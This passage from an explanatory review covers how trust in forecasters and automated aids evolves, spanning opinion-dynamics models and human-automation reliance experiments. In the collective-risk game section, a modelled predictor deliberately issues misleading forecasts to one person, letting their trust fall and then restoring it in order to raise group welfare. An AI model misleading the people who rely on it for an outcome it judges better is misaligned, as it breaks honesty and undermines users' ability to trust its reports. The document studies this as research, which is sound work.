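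The market has to avoid jumps for the same reason. A trader who bought S whenever its price was below 0.5 and sold it otherwise would profit every time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require trades to change continuously with prices, so a trader who switches from buying to selling at 0.5 trades almost nothing near that price. Continuity also guarantees, by Brouwer's theorem, that the program can find suitable prices each day.

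### A public predictor in a game of cooperation

Góis and colleagues combine a public predictor, trust that changes with its record, and people whose results depend on one another. In their collective-risk game, each person starts with a sum of money and can pay part of it to help prevent a disaster. If too few people in a group pay, everyone in it loses all their money with some probability. A person gains from paying only if the group is exactly one payer short, so everyone wants the disaster prevented but would rather others paid.

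The predictor publishes a probability that each person will pay. Each person also has a fixed expectation about others, combines the two by the mixture formula, and revises trust in the predictor after each round. A person pays if the probability of being the one missing payer exceeds

cost of paying / risk of losing the money,

with both measured as shares of the money at stake. This is Chow's cut-off for the game. Trust is therefore graded, but actions are all or nothing.

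Góis and colleagues first look at a predictor that aims only for accuracy, in one large group whose members trust it completely. The predictor refits by predicting that each person will repeat their last action. Suppose the group has ten people and needs five payers. If the first prediction is five payers, those five pay, and the prediction stays correct. If it is four, each of the other six sees that one more payer is needed, so those six pay and the predicted four do not. The next prediction is then six payers, so each person thinks their own payment is unnecessary, and nobody pays. With any other first prediction, nobody pays from the start.

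After that, the predictor correctly announces that nobody will pay, and each person correctly concludes that paying alone would be pointless. If every number of payers from none to ten is equally likely at the start, the group has a one in eleven chance of avoiding this result. For a hundred people who need fifty payers, the chance is one in 101, so a predictor that becomes perfectly accurate almost always leaves the group with its worst outcome.

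In simulations of 20 networked people whose trust could change, the predictor was a neural network. When it was trained for accuracy, cooperation was very low unless groups needed only 20% or 30% of their members to pay. Training it for welfare raised cooperation but lowered accuracy. The welfare training assumed access to information that a real forecaster seldom has about how people form their trust and make their decisions.

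Trust oscillates in an example with three people in a row. Each end person forms a group with the middle person, and that group succeeds only if both pay. All three people also form a group, which needs two payers. All three groups succeed only if everyone pays, but the middle person pays only when they expect exactly one of the others to pay. The predictor therefore has to mislead the middle person to get everyone to pay.

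Paying costs 30% of a person's money and the risk of losing it is 50%, so the cut-off is 0.6. Without the predictor, each person expects each of the others to pay with probability 0.8. The middle person therefore puts the chance of exactly one other person paying at 0.32, which is below the cut-off, and doesn't pay. The rounds below follow from the model's formulas. When the predictor can get everyone to pay, it uses the least misleading forecast that works, which is that one end person will certainly pay and the other probably won't.

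| Round | Middle person's trust | Forecasts that the two end people will pay | Who pays | Groups that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% and 12% | Everyone | 3 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0% and 0% | Nobody | 0 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 100% and 34% | Everyone | 3 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 100% and 29% | Everyone | 3 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 100% and 15% | Everyone | 3 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0% and 0% | Nobody | 0 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 100% and 36% | Everyone | 3 |

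In every successful round, both end people pay, so the forecast for one of them looks bad and the middle person's trust falls. Once trust is below about 0.41, no forecast can persuade the middle person to pay. The predictor then gives up a round by announcing that nobody will pay. This forecast comes true, and because the middle person had expected the others to pay, it multiplies the odds of trusting the predictor by 25. Góis and colleagues prove that a predictor that gives moderate weight to future rounds does best by letting trust fall and restoring it in this way. Trust never settles, however long the record, because the predictor's forecasts are sometimes better and sometimes worse than the middle person's own expectation.

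This does not show that graded trust is itself unstable. The predictor was maximising welfare rather than accuracy, and it deliberately sacrificed the middle person's trust to do so. The people in the model also acted on a cut-off, so the result does not show how trust would have changed if they could have paid in part. A predictor that maximised accuracy would have produced no oscillation with the same three people and the same Bayesian rule. It would have predicted in every round that nobody would pay, and trust in it would have approached 100% while all three groups failed.

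## Groups whose members trust only those who roughly agree

The people in the collective-risk game all listened to one public predictor. In many groups people learn from one another, so every member is both a learner and a predictor for the rest. In bounded-confidence models of groups, each person averages the opinions within a fixed distance of their own and ignores all others.

In these models, trust has a hard cut-off based on disagreement and ignores track records. Members give no weight to a colleague who has been right for years if that colleague's opinion is too far from their own, and full weight to an unreliable one whose opinion is close. Most of these models also contain no true answer and no outcomes, so they can show whether a group will end up agreeing but not whether it will be right.

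### Three people and a bound

Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause proposed the best-known version. As Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, sets it out, everyone moves in each round to

new opinion = average of all opinions within the bound, including one's own.

Suppose three people put the chance of rain at 0, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Round | Opinions with a bound of 0.29 | Opinions with a bound of 0.31 |
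|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0.30, 0.60 | 0, 0.30, 0.60 |
| 1 | 0, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 |
| 2 | 0, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 |

With the smaller bound, no two people are close enough to listen to each other, so nobody ever changes their opinion. With the larger bound, the outer two both listen to the person in the middle, and after one round they are 0.30 apart. That is close enough for them to listen to each other too, so all three agree after the second round.

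The order in which people talk can matter as much as the bound. In a model by Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and others, two people meet at random and both move to the midpoint if they are within the bound. With a bound of 0.31, the first meeting that changes anything is between the middle person and one of the outer two. If it is the person at 0, both move to 0.15, which leaves the third person 0.45 away and permanently out of reach. The three therefore always end up divided under the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule, although the same bound brings them to full agreement under the Hegselmann–Krause rule.

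Lorenz reports that opinions in both models always settle if everyone has the same bound. Any two people then either agree exactly or differ by more than the bound.

### Why the jump makes the mathematics hard

Ceragioli and Frasca (2010), in *Continuous-time Discontinuous Equations in Bounded Confidence Opinion Dynamics*, studied a version in which opinions move continuously instead of in rounds. With the bound set at 1, each person's opinion changes at the rate

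sum of (other person's opinion − own opinion), over everyone less than 1 away.

The standard theorems guarantee that such an equation has exactly one solution if the rates change smoothly with the opinions. Here the rates jump whenever the distance between two people crosses the bound. Suppose two people are exactly 1 apart. They may stay there forever, since they are not less than 1 apart. But they may also start moving toward each other at any moment, because once they are slightly closer, the equation makes them keep converging. Both histories fit the equation at every instant except possibly the one at which the movement starts, so the starting opinions do not determine what happens.

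Ceragioli and Frasca therefore used a broader definition, the Krasovskii solution. At a jump, it allows any weighted average of the rates at nearby opinions. They proved that such a solution exists from any starting point and continues for all time. The group's average opinion never changes, the range of opinions never widens, and two people with different opinions never swap order. In every solution, opinions settle into clusters, where any two people either agree or are at least 1 apart. A starting point can still have more than one solution, and two people who start with the same opinion may even drift apart.

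The difficulty also arises with other kinds of cut-off. Ceragioli, Frasca and colleagues needed generalised solutions for a rule under which each person listens to a fixed number of people whose opinions are closest to their own, however much those opinions differ (*Generalized solutions to opinion dynamics models with discontinuities*, 2021).

The jump also interferes with ordinary stability analysis. To find out whether a settled group would return to its position after a small disturbance, mathematicians usually calculate how the rates change as the opinions shift slightly. This slope does not exist at the cut-off, and the same problem arises when a learning program has to adjust a hard cut-off on trust.

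### Smoothing the bound

Brooks, Chodrow and Porter (2022), in *Emergence of Polarization in a Sigmoidal Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics*, replaced the jump with a logistic curve. If two people's opinions differ by d, each gives the other the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(γ(d² − δ))),

and everyone moves towards the weighted average of the people they are linked to. Here γ (gamma) sets the steepness, and δ is the square of the bound, so δ = 0.25 puts the bound at a distance of 0.5. At γ = 0 all weights are one half, and the model becomes plain averaging. As γ grows, the curve approaches a step at the bound, just as the logistic weight on trust did. Brooks and colleagues show that the stable resting positions of the smooth model then approach those of the hard one.

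For any finite γ, however, the weight never reaches zero, so the group must eventually agree if nobody is stubborn and everyone is linked, directly or through others. The highest opinion falls whenever its holder is linked to someone with a lower one, and the lowest rises in the same way, so opinions stop changing only when they are all equal.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. In this example, there are two camps of ten people whose opinions are 1 apart, with everyone linked to everyone and δ = 0.25. One unit of time is how long a person would take to close 63% of the gap to a single fixed opinion. The times below follow from the model's equations.

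| Steepness γ | Weight across the gap at the start | Time until the gap has halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 43 |
| 20 | 0.0000003 | About 39,000 |
| 40 | 0.0000000000001 | About 60 billion |
| Hard cut-off | 0 | Never |

If one unit of time is a day, the camps get halfway to agreement in six weeks at γ = 10 but take more than a century at γ = 20. For practical purposes, the steep curves leave the group as divided as the hard cut-off does.

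Influence can also decline smoothly and still reach zero. Gandica and Deffuant (2024), in *Bounded confidence model on growing populations*, point out that under the usual rule a person moves the most in response to someone just inside the bound, and not at all in response to someone just outside it. They tested a rule under which influence shrinks to zero as the disagreement approaches the bound. In populations of fixed size, this almost eliminated the small clusters that often form between or beside the main ones, while the main clusters remained.

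This kind of smoothing made groups split at a wider bound. The simulations used groups that began with 1,000 people and kept growing, with opinions from 0 to 1. Under the usual rule, the typical result changed from one main cluster to two at a bound between 0.25 and 0.29. Under the smooth rule, the change came between 0.29 and 0.33, probably because that rule weakens influence inside the bound and adds none outside it.

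### Stubborn members

Brooks and colleagues also include zealots, people whose opinions never change. Two zealots with different opinions make full agreement impossible at any steepness γ. When γ is close to zero, the other members have only one stable set of opinions, spread out between those of the zealots. At γ = 0, they reach it from any starting point. With steeper curves, sharply divided groups can persist.

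How easily a group divides depends on who is linked to whom. Suppose one zealot holds the opinion −1 and another +1, everyone else is linked to both, and all of the others start at 0. Now divide these others into two equal camps, in which each person has k links to the opposite camp, and push the camps slightly apart. A result by Brooks and colleagues implies that the split grows if

k < v(2γ(1 − v) − 1) / u,

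where u is the weight between people who agree and v is the weight at a distance of 1. With δ = 1, v is one half. The split then grows once γ passes about 2.9 if each person has one link to the other camp, but only past about 11 if each has five. A drift of the whole group towards one of the zealots starts earlier and grows faster, so a growing split does not by itself ensure that the group ends up divided.

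An existing division can last even when trust falls more gradually with disagreement. Brooks and colleagues analyse a group of twenty split into two circles of ten, where each person is linked to everyone in their own circle and to one member of the other. With γ = 2 and δ = 1, the equations have a stable state in which one circle sits at about 0.99 and the other at −0.99. People on opposite sides still give each other a weight of about 0.003. This would eventually bring them together, but the nearby zealot pulls each circle back much more strongly. If the two camps instead cut across the circles, so that each person has five links to the opposite camp, no evenly divided state exists at these settings.

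### When people share evidence

None of these groups has any evidence to learn from. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) adds evidence. Its example is the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which doctors on each side distrust the other side's evidence, even though they want to help the same patients and can read the same studies.

In the model, scientists choose between two treatments, A and B. They know that A works half the time. B works slightly more often, but they know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Scientists whose credence that B is better is above one half use B and share their results with everyone. Those whose credence is below one half use A and learn nothing new from it.

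Scientists trust their own results fully. They trust another's results less the further apart their credences are, using Jeffrey's rule, a form of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence. In this model it amounts to moving only a fraction

w = 1 − md

of the way that fully trusted evidence would have moved them, where d is the difference between the two credences and m is the strength of mistrust. Once md reaches 1, the weight is zero and stays there. Trust therefore falls in a straight line, without a jump.

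Suppose m = 2, Ann is 60% sure that B is better, and Ben is 25% sure. Ann runs a trial whose result multiplies the odds in favour of B by 5, which raises her credence to 88%. If Ben fully trusted the result, he would move to 62.5%. Because the two start 0.35 apart, he moves only 30% of the way, to 36%. Both have moved towards the truth, but they are now 0.52 apart, so Ben ignores Ann. He will never change his mind unless a run of misleading results brings her credence close enough to his again.

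O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with groups of 2 to 20 scientists and m between 0 and 3. Half of all runs ended in a lasting split, in which some members were over 99% sure that B was better and the rest preferred A. Another 40% ended in agreement on B, and 10% on A. These shares depend on the settings, but without mistrust every run ended in agreement. Stronger mistrust also left more people wrongly preferring A.

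Groups can therefore still split when trust is graded. Whether a split can last forever depends on whether trust reaches zero at some level of disagreement. At m = 1, it does so only between people who are completely certain of opposite views, and every group in the simulations eventually agreed, although agreement took two to three times as long as with full trust. At m = 1.1, someone with a credence of 4% ignores a colleague at 99%. The results were similar with logistic and exponential curves that fell to the point where people ignore the evidence. With a curve that came close to that point without reaching it, splits were temporary in theory, but O'Connor and Weatherall found that they could last long enough to be effectively stable.

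A lasting split in this model resembles the lock-out of the pump operator, because the sceptics never use B and ignore everyone who does. If they occasionally tried B at random, the results should eventually change their minds, since they fully trust their own results. An earlier model by Hegselmann and Krause, which O'Connor and Weatherall describe, supports this. When each person's opinion was also pulled slightly towards the truth, to represent their own evidence, everyone eventually reached the truth, even though they listened only to people who roughly agreed with them.

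Ben also trusts Ann less because she disagrees with him, just as the farmer trusted the surveyor less for reporting rot. O'Connor and Weatherall call this justifiable because a person's own beliefs are the clearest available guide to whether someone else has judged well. But Ben could check Ann's results by repeating one of her trials.

### Hard and smooth bounds against data

Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, compared several of these rules on 15 datasets from laboratory games, the US Congress, social media and a prediction market. They fitted a constant weight, a hard bound, the sigmoidal curve, a curve that lets distant opinions repel, and a flexible curve with no fixed shape. They scored each on how well it predicted the opinion changes of people left out of the fit.

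Neither the hard bound nor its smooth version did well. When one of the four fixed formulas did best, it almost always differed negligibly from a constant weight. The flexible curve beat the constant weight on 9 of the 14 sets in which any rule predicted better than chance. Influence therefore often varies with disagreement, but not in a way that the standard formulas described. No set showed people moving away from opinions far from their own.

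Attention mattered more than the shape of the curve: prediction improved on 14 of the 15 sets when Thompson and colleagues allowed for people attending to one source at a time and sometimes not responding at all. In one online game, players also took account of a source's reliability, which bounded-confidence models leave out. They saw another estimate with a statement of how reliable its source was. The estimated share of responses that showed any influence was 81% for sources described as 80% reliable and 45% for those described as 20% reliable.

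The clearest sign of a bound on trust came from the House and the Senate, where members seemed to respond to colleagues with similar voting records and much less to those with very different ones. But most colleagues with very different records belong to the other party, so the pattern may reflect party membership more than distance in voting record. Members' opinions may also change in similar ways because they face the same events, and Thompson and colleagues claim only to predict changes of opinion, not to explain them.

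The comparison may also be biased against cut-offs. Before fitting, Thompson and colleagues removed every case in which an opinion did not change, which in one group of experiments was more than half of them. Someone who ignores a distant opinion produces such a case. The online game avoids this problem, because players gave their estimates by clicking on a screen and no two clicks fell on the same spot. In that game, the constant weight predicted best at all three levels of reliability once the model allowed for players who did not respond.

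## How people come to rely on predictors

In experiments on automated aids, researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate how much they trust the aid, and reliance by recording whether they use it. People see the aid succeed and fail many times, so researchers can track how trust and reliance develop. Trust ratings mostly change gradually, while use often changes all at once.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

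In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, either by hand or with an automatic controller. Whether operators used the controller depended on how their trust in it compared with their confidence in their own manual control, as well as on what they had been doing before and their individual biases. The cut-off is therefore relative, and two operators who trust the controller equally may choose differently if one is more confident working by hand.

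Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned the finding into a model with four steps:

1. The operator's belief about the controller's capability moves part of the way towards its true capability, provided the operator can observe it.
2. Trust moves halfway from its old value to that belief, with some random variation.
3. Self-confidence follows the operator's belief about their own manual skill in the same way.
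4. The operator switches to automatic control when trust exceeds self-confidence by more than 0.27, and to manual control when it falls short by more than 0.27. Otherwise the operator carries on as before.

The last step uses two cut-offs, like a thermostat. Suppose self-confidence stays at 0.60, trust starts at 0.90, and a fault reduces the controller's capability from 0.90 to 0.10. If belief moves half the remaining distance to the actual capability at each step, trust falls to 0.70, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25, ignoring random variation. The operator keeps using the faulty controller for three steps and abandons it completely at the fourth, when trust drops below 0.33. If a less informative display means that belief moves only a tenth of the distance each time, the operator switches at the thirteenth step. After the controller is repaired, the operator returns to it only when trust rises above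 0.87.

Gao and Lee compared the model with an experiment in which 24 people ran a pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials over three days. Faults affected either the automatic or the manual control and grew over a series of ten trials. Within a trial, people spent nearly all of their time in one mode. The model accounted for 74 to 79% of the variance in how much people used each mode across the four conditions. In one condition, it accounted for 79% with the cut-offs at 0.27. Setting them to zero made the simulated operators switch constantly, and the figure fell to 6%. Setting them to 0.7 kept the operators in whichever mode they chose first, and the figure fell to 4%.

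These figures are good evidence of inertia but weaker evidence of a sharp cut-off. Gao and Lee chose several of the settings, including the 0.27, by searching for values that fitted the same data. The controller's capability also stayed constant within each trial, so operators had little reason to change modes partway through.

The model also treats selective feedback differently from the pump example. When operators cannot observe the controller, their belief drifts back towards its initial value, so an operator who started out optimistic may eventually try a rejected controller again. This drift would prevent a permanent lock-out. But the experiment hardly tested it, because each trial began in automatic mode, which let every operator observe the controller again. Changing the speed of the drift improved the model's fit slightly in one condition and not at all in the other three.

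### Trust ratings after every trial

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, modelled trust ratings. They used data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. A detector that was correct 70, 80 or 90% of the time signalled whether it had found a threat. Participants could see either the steering display or the pictures, but not both at once, so they had to stop steering to check the pictures. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

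The model is Beta updating with unequal steps. A success adds a number wˢ to the count of hits, a failure adds wᶠ to the count of misses, and predicted trust is hits divided by the total. Each person has their own wˢ, wᶠ and starting counts. Guo and Yang wanted the model to reproduce three regularities from earlier experiments:

- trust at one moment depends strongly on trust the moment before;
- failures usually change trust more than successes do;
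- trust settles down as experience accumulates.

Ordinary Beta updating produces all three when trust is above one half. At a trust of 0.8, a failure lowers trust about four times as much as a success raises it, even when both count equally, because 0.8 is further from 0 than from 1. So a bigger reaction to failures doesn't prove that people overreact to them. The fitted values of wˢ and wᶠ are a better test, and wᶠ was larger for most participants.

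Unequal steps also change where trust settles. For a detector that is right with probability r, it approaches

r·wˢ / (r·wˢ + (1 − r)·wᶠ).

Guo and Yang illustrate their model with a person who gives each success a weight of wˢ = 20 and each failure a weight of wᶠ = 50. This person's trust settles at about 0.62 for a detector that is right 80% of the time, and at 0.78 for one that is right 90% of the time. With more experience, they become more certain of these estimates, which are too low. If they used a hard cut-off at 0.8, they would eventually reject both detectors.

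To test the model, Guo and Yang predicted each person's ratings using the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings, and one further rating every ten trials. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two earlier models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, though Guo and Yang had altered both to use only the detector's record. The error fell to 0.059 when people reported their trust every second trial and rose to 0.085 when they did so every 25th.

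These results show that a graded model can track most people's ratings. They are weaker evidence that the formula is right, because many ratings barely changed after the early trials. Repeating a person's last rating might have done nearly as well, but Guo and Yang did not include that comparison.

Four participants reported almost no trust throughout, and others gave ratings that rose and fell in ways the detector's record did not explain. Guo and Yang call the first group disbelievers, the second oscillators, and the remaining participants Bayesian decision makers.

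### Three kinds of participant

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three groups among 130 people in a similar task with a less reliable detector, which was right 62 to 70% of the time.

| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Typical error in predicting their trust | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.243 |
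| Followed the detector without checking | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Checked the pictures themselves | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Steering score, out of 1,000 | 695 | 562 | 712 |
| Detection score, out of 500 | 387 | 402 | 375 |
| Total score | 1,082 | 963 | 1,087 |

The name "Bayesian" is too strong for the largest group. Chung and Yang sorted people by their average trust and by how well the Beta model predicted their ratings, so fitting the model was part of what put someone in that group. The model predicted the disbelievers almost as well, although steady low ratings are easy to predict. For disbelievers, a failure counted on average about 15 times as much as a success. Only the oscillators, 11% of the sample, clearly did not fit the model.

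The Bayesian group did not show the extra weight on failures that Guo and Yang found. Its average weight was 2.21 for successes (wˢ) and 1.88 for failures (wᶠ). At the group's average settings, a failure still lowers trust more than a success raises it, because trust starts at about 0.64. After 100 trials with a detector that is right 66% of the time, trust reaches about 0.66. This match is partly luck, since the group's trust started close to the detector's accuracy.

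Chung and Yang also tried to predict a person's group from seven characteristics, including extraversion, neuroticism and the expectation that automation performs almost perfectly. Their program was right for 70% of the people it was tested on, but guessing "Bayesian" for everyone would have been right for 70% of the full sample. The program did, however, identify some of the disbelievers and oscillators. A designer would probably learn more from a person's first few ratings than from a personality questionnaire.

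### Switching in a simulated car

*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance during Automated Driving* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) uses a hard cut-off for reliance and graded values for the states behind it. In the study, 16 people drove a simulated car through a city with construction zones and could turn the automation on or off at any time. The simulation paused at intersections, where they rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload from 0 to 100.

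In the model, each of the three ratings changes gradually. Trust, for example, follows

new T = a·T + b·d + c,

where d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to each driver. The driver uses the automation if trust is above a personal cut-off, perceived risk is below another, or workload is above a third. Meeting any one condition is enough, so an overworked driver may use automation that he or she does not trust much.

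When Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to each driver's whole record, it correctly identified whether the automation was on or off more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. For three of those 13, no rating in the model ever crossed a cut-off, so the model predicted that they would never change modes. That was right 90% of the time for one driver and all of the time for the other two. Their records contain almost no evidence about a cut-off. Among the other ten, trust alone triggered the switches for five, perceived risk alone for two, and a combination for three.

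Predicting new behaviour was harder than fitting past behaviour. The model fitted seven drivers well on every measure, so Jeevanandam and Jain refitted it to the first half of each driver's record and used it to predict the second half.

| Driver | Accuracy on the second half |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 6 | 100% |
| 9 | 67% |
| 12 | 36% |
| 15 | 88% |

The model predicted all three times that driver 3 took over in the second half. For drivers 1 and 12, it was wrong more often than right. Driver 1's reported workload did not change in the first half, so the model could not learn how it would respond later. The model has twelve adjustable numbers per driver, and half a record contained only about seven ratings of each state.

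The automation in this experiment never failed, though the drivers did not know it was fully reliable. The model can therefore describe how trust responds to difficult roads but not to the automation's mistakes. Jeevanandam and Jain also built the cut-offs into the model and did not compare them with a gradual rule for using the automation, so the model's fit does not show that drivers decide by cut-off.

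### Why both descriptions can be right

The graded model of the drone task and the cut-off model of the driving task are compatible because they predict different measurements. A person can move a trust rating from 70 to 67, but can only turn a car's automation on or off. If trust falls gradually and use depends on whether trust exceeds some level, both models are correct.

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes one way a graded estimate can lead to an all-or-nothing choice. Participants searched aerial pictures for a target and chose help from either an automated assistant, whose immediate hint was right 70% of the time, or a human commander, whose hint was always right but came after five seconds.

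In their model, the person remembers each earlier choice, its circumstances and its result. When a new choice comes up, the person blends the results of similar memories into an expected result for each option and picks the better one. Recent and frequent experiences count for more. An experience from t steps ago adds to the strength of a memory in proportion to t^(−d), where d is positive. With d = 0.5, an experience 100 steps old contributes a tenth as much as the latest one. With the Beta rating scheme's forgetting factor of r = 0.9, it would contribute almost nothing.

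When Lebiere and colleagues queried the model for its general expectation about the assistant, the result was close to the reliability ratings people gave after the same amount of experience. The expectation is graded, but the choice depends only on which option ranks highest. This repeats Lee and Moray's finding with a human helper in place of the operator's own skill.

Reliance based on a hard cut-off can look gradual. Suppose a driver turns the automation on whenever trust is above 0.70, but trust varies at random from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 0.10. At an average trust of 0.75, the driver uses the automation 69% of the time, and at 0.80, 84% of the time. A driver with no cut-off who chose at random with those same probabilities would use it just as often. To tell the two rules apart, researchers would need to check whether use follows trust from moment to moment, which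 occasional ratings cannot show.

Differences between people have a similar effect. If every household in the flood town has its own cut-off, the town as a whole responds gradually. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured such a gradual response. Sixty people inspected phone screens for scratches with an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time during training. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants pressed a button when they first judged that the aid had got worse.

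The model that Tan and colleagues fitted implies the following chances that a typical participant had pressed the button within 100 trials.

| Actual fall in reliability | Aid right 75% of the time at first | Aid right 90% of the time at first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People varied widely around these averages. When an aid fell from 75% to 70%, the chance of pressing the button was 24% for someone one standard deviation less inclined to report than the typical participant, and 94% for someone one standard deviation more inclined. The group's curve rises gradually, but each press was a single decision, and the curve doesn't show how sharply any one person's judgement changed.

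Tan and colleagues summarise the results with a "detection threshold", the fall by which half of the reports had been made. After 100 trials, it was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. After 20 trials, the estimated thresholds were 18 and 16 points, well beyond the largest fall anyone experienced. The 50% mark is a convention of the analysis, so the threshold is not evidence that people have a cut-off there.

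Tan and colleagues suggest that a good start makes people dismiss early errors as chance. That would explain why the 90% aid drew fewer reports when nothing had changed. But reports for this aid also rose faster as the fall in accuracy grew, which has a simpler explanation. If errors occur at random, an aid that is right 90% of the time makes about 10 errors in 100 trials, give or take 3, and one that is right 75% of the time makes about 25, give or take 4. Five extra errors are easier to notice among 10 than among 25. The 31% of false reports at the lower level show that people can abandon an aid over ordinary bad luck, as the farmer did when one miss took the forecaster below the cut-off.

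### Where the 70% figure comes from

Automation researchers often cite about 70% reliability as the minimum for a useful aid. Chung and Yang, for example, say that aids below 70% make performance worse. The usual source for this figure is a 2007 review by the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who compared people working with imperfect aids to people working without any.

In *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) call that review an informal meta-analysis of 16 studies. In all 16, participants could see the raw information as well as the aid's advice, and had either been told that the aid was imperfect or experienced its errors in training. The figure is therefore weak evidence about people who cannot check the advice or who expect it to be faultless.

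Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise more formally with 12 studies. They found that more reliable aids helped more, and they estimated the break-even point at 65%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, which is too wide to support a rule. Its lower end is below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing in a task with two equally likely answers.

They wanted the figure to judge Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Whether the program passed depended on how many uneventful pairs of aircraft they included, because every pair that stays safely apart without a warning counts as a correct answer. For the same program behaviour, reliability was above the whole confidence interval when they included a large number of these pairs and below it when they left them all out.

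The detector in Chung and Yang's experiment has the same problem. In every version, it caught 80% of the threats and correctly cleared 60% of the safe pictures. Its overall reliability varied only because the number of threats varied.

| Overall reliability | Threats in 100 trials | "Danger" is right | "Clear" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 10 | 18% | 96% |
| 66% | 30 | 46% | 88% |
| 70% | 50 | 67% | 75% |

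The first version is the least useful by the 70% rule. But suppose a participant accepts every "clear" and checks the pictures after every "danger", and that checking always gives the right answer. In 100 trials, this participant checks 44 times and overlooks 2 threats with the first version, compared with 60 checks and 10 overlooked threats with the version that reaches 70%. A single cut-off on overall reliability would therefore rule out the first version, even though it saves more work and leads to fewer mistakes.

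This may be one reason Chung and Yang found no significant difference between reliability levels in the proportions of the three types of participant. The levels were close together, and the detector distinguished threats from safe pictures equally well at all of them.

Even if the right minimum reliability were known, people would not necessarily apply it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts it nearer 75% and reports that people may keep relying on an aid below that level, even when they would do better to ignore it. When an aid is more reliable than the person, the two together usually do better than the person alone but worse than someone who always followed the aid. People therefore seem to rely too much on poor aids and too little on good ones, as would happen if their reliance changed less than the aid's reliability.

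### Helping people judge a predictor

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, collected 96 publications on attempts to match people's trust to what a system can do. They left out studies that tested only whether an explanation raised trust, because higher trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. They found that researchers often measured calibration in ways that made it hard to tell how well an intervention had worked. All the experiments took place online or in laboratories rather than in ordinary workplaces.

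Better information about a system's state can help people judge how far to trust it. In the pasteurisation experiment, half of the operators heard sounds that reflected what the plant was doing, and the other half heard unrelated noise. According to Gao and Lee, the operators who heard the meaningful sounds matched their trust to the controller's capability better and changed their reliance on it more readily.

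More information can also do harm. Wischnewski and colleagues report that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors found that people who saw more of a model's inner workings became worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes, possibly because they had too much to take in. Lebiere and colleagues point out that an attacker could reduce a system's accuracy while leaving its reliability indicators unchanged, which would mislead people who had learned to depend on them.

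A designer can show how sure a system is in several ways, such as giving its stated confidence as a number, sorting it into bands, or withholding advice when confidence is low. The effect of this choice depends on the user. Suppose a perfectly calibrated adviser answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 40 of them, 70% on another 40 and 50% on the remaining 20, and gets 36, 28 and 10 right. Working alone, one user would get 65% of the questions right and another 85%, at every level of the adviser's confidence. Both users know how accurate each kind of advice is and follow it when it is more accurate than they are.

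| What the users see | Correct answers, 65% user | Correct answers, 85% user |
|---|---|---|
| Advice without any confidence | 74 | 85 |
| Confidence as a number | 77 | 87 |
| Two bands, "high" for 90% and "low" for the rest | 75 | 87 |
| Advice only when confidence is 60% or more, without the number | 77 | 85 |

The number is at least as good as any other option for both users. The bands hurt the weaker user because "low" mixes advice that is right 70% of the time with advice that is right 50% of the time. Withholding some advice suits the weaker user but doesn't help the stronger one, because the remaining advice is right only 80% of the time. Like any hard cut-off, withholding works for users whose needs match the cut-off the designer chose.

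The weaker user's results also show why researchers should report reliance on right and wrong advice separately.

| What the 65% user sees | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice without any confidence | 74 of 74 | 26 of 26 |
| Confidence as a number | 64 of 74 | 16 of 26 |
| Two bands | 36 of 74 | 4 of 26 |

With the bands, the user follows 12 fewer pieces of wrong advice than with the number, but also 28 fewer pieces of right advice. The bands therefore lead to fewer correct answers, but a study that counted only how often users followed wrong advice would make the bands look better.

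Real users are unlikely to be this consistent. They have to learn what the adviser's numbers mean and how accurate their own judgments are, and they may do neither well. The numbers also help less if the adviser is overconfident. The example gives the most each display could achieve with ideal users, and experiments are needed to measure how much of that benefit real users get.

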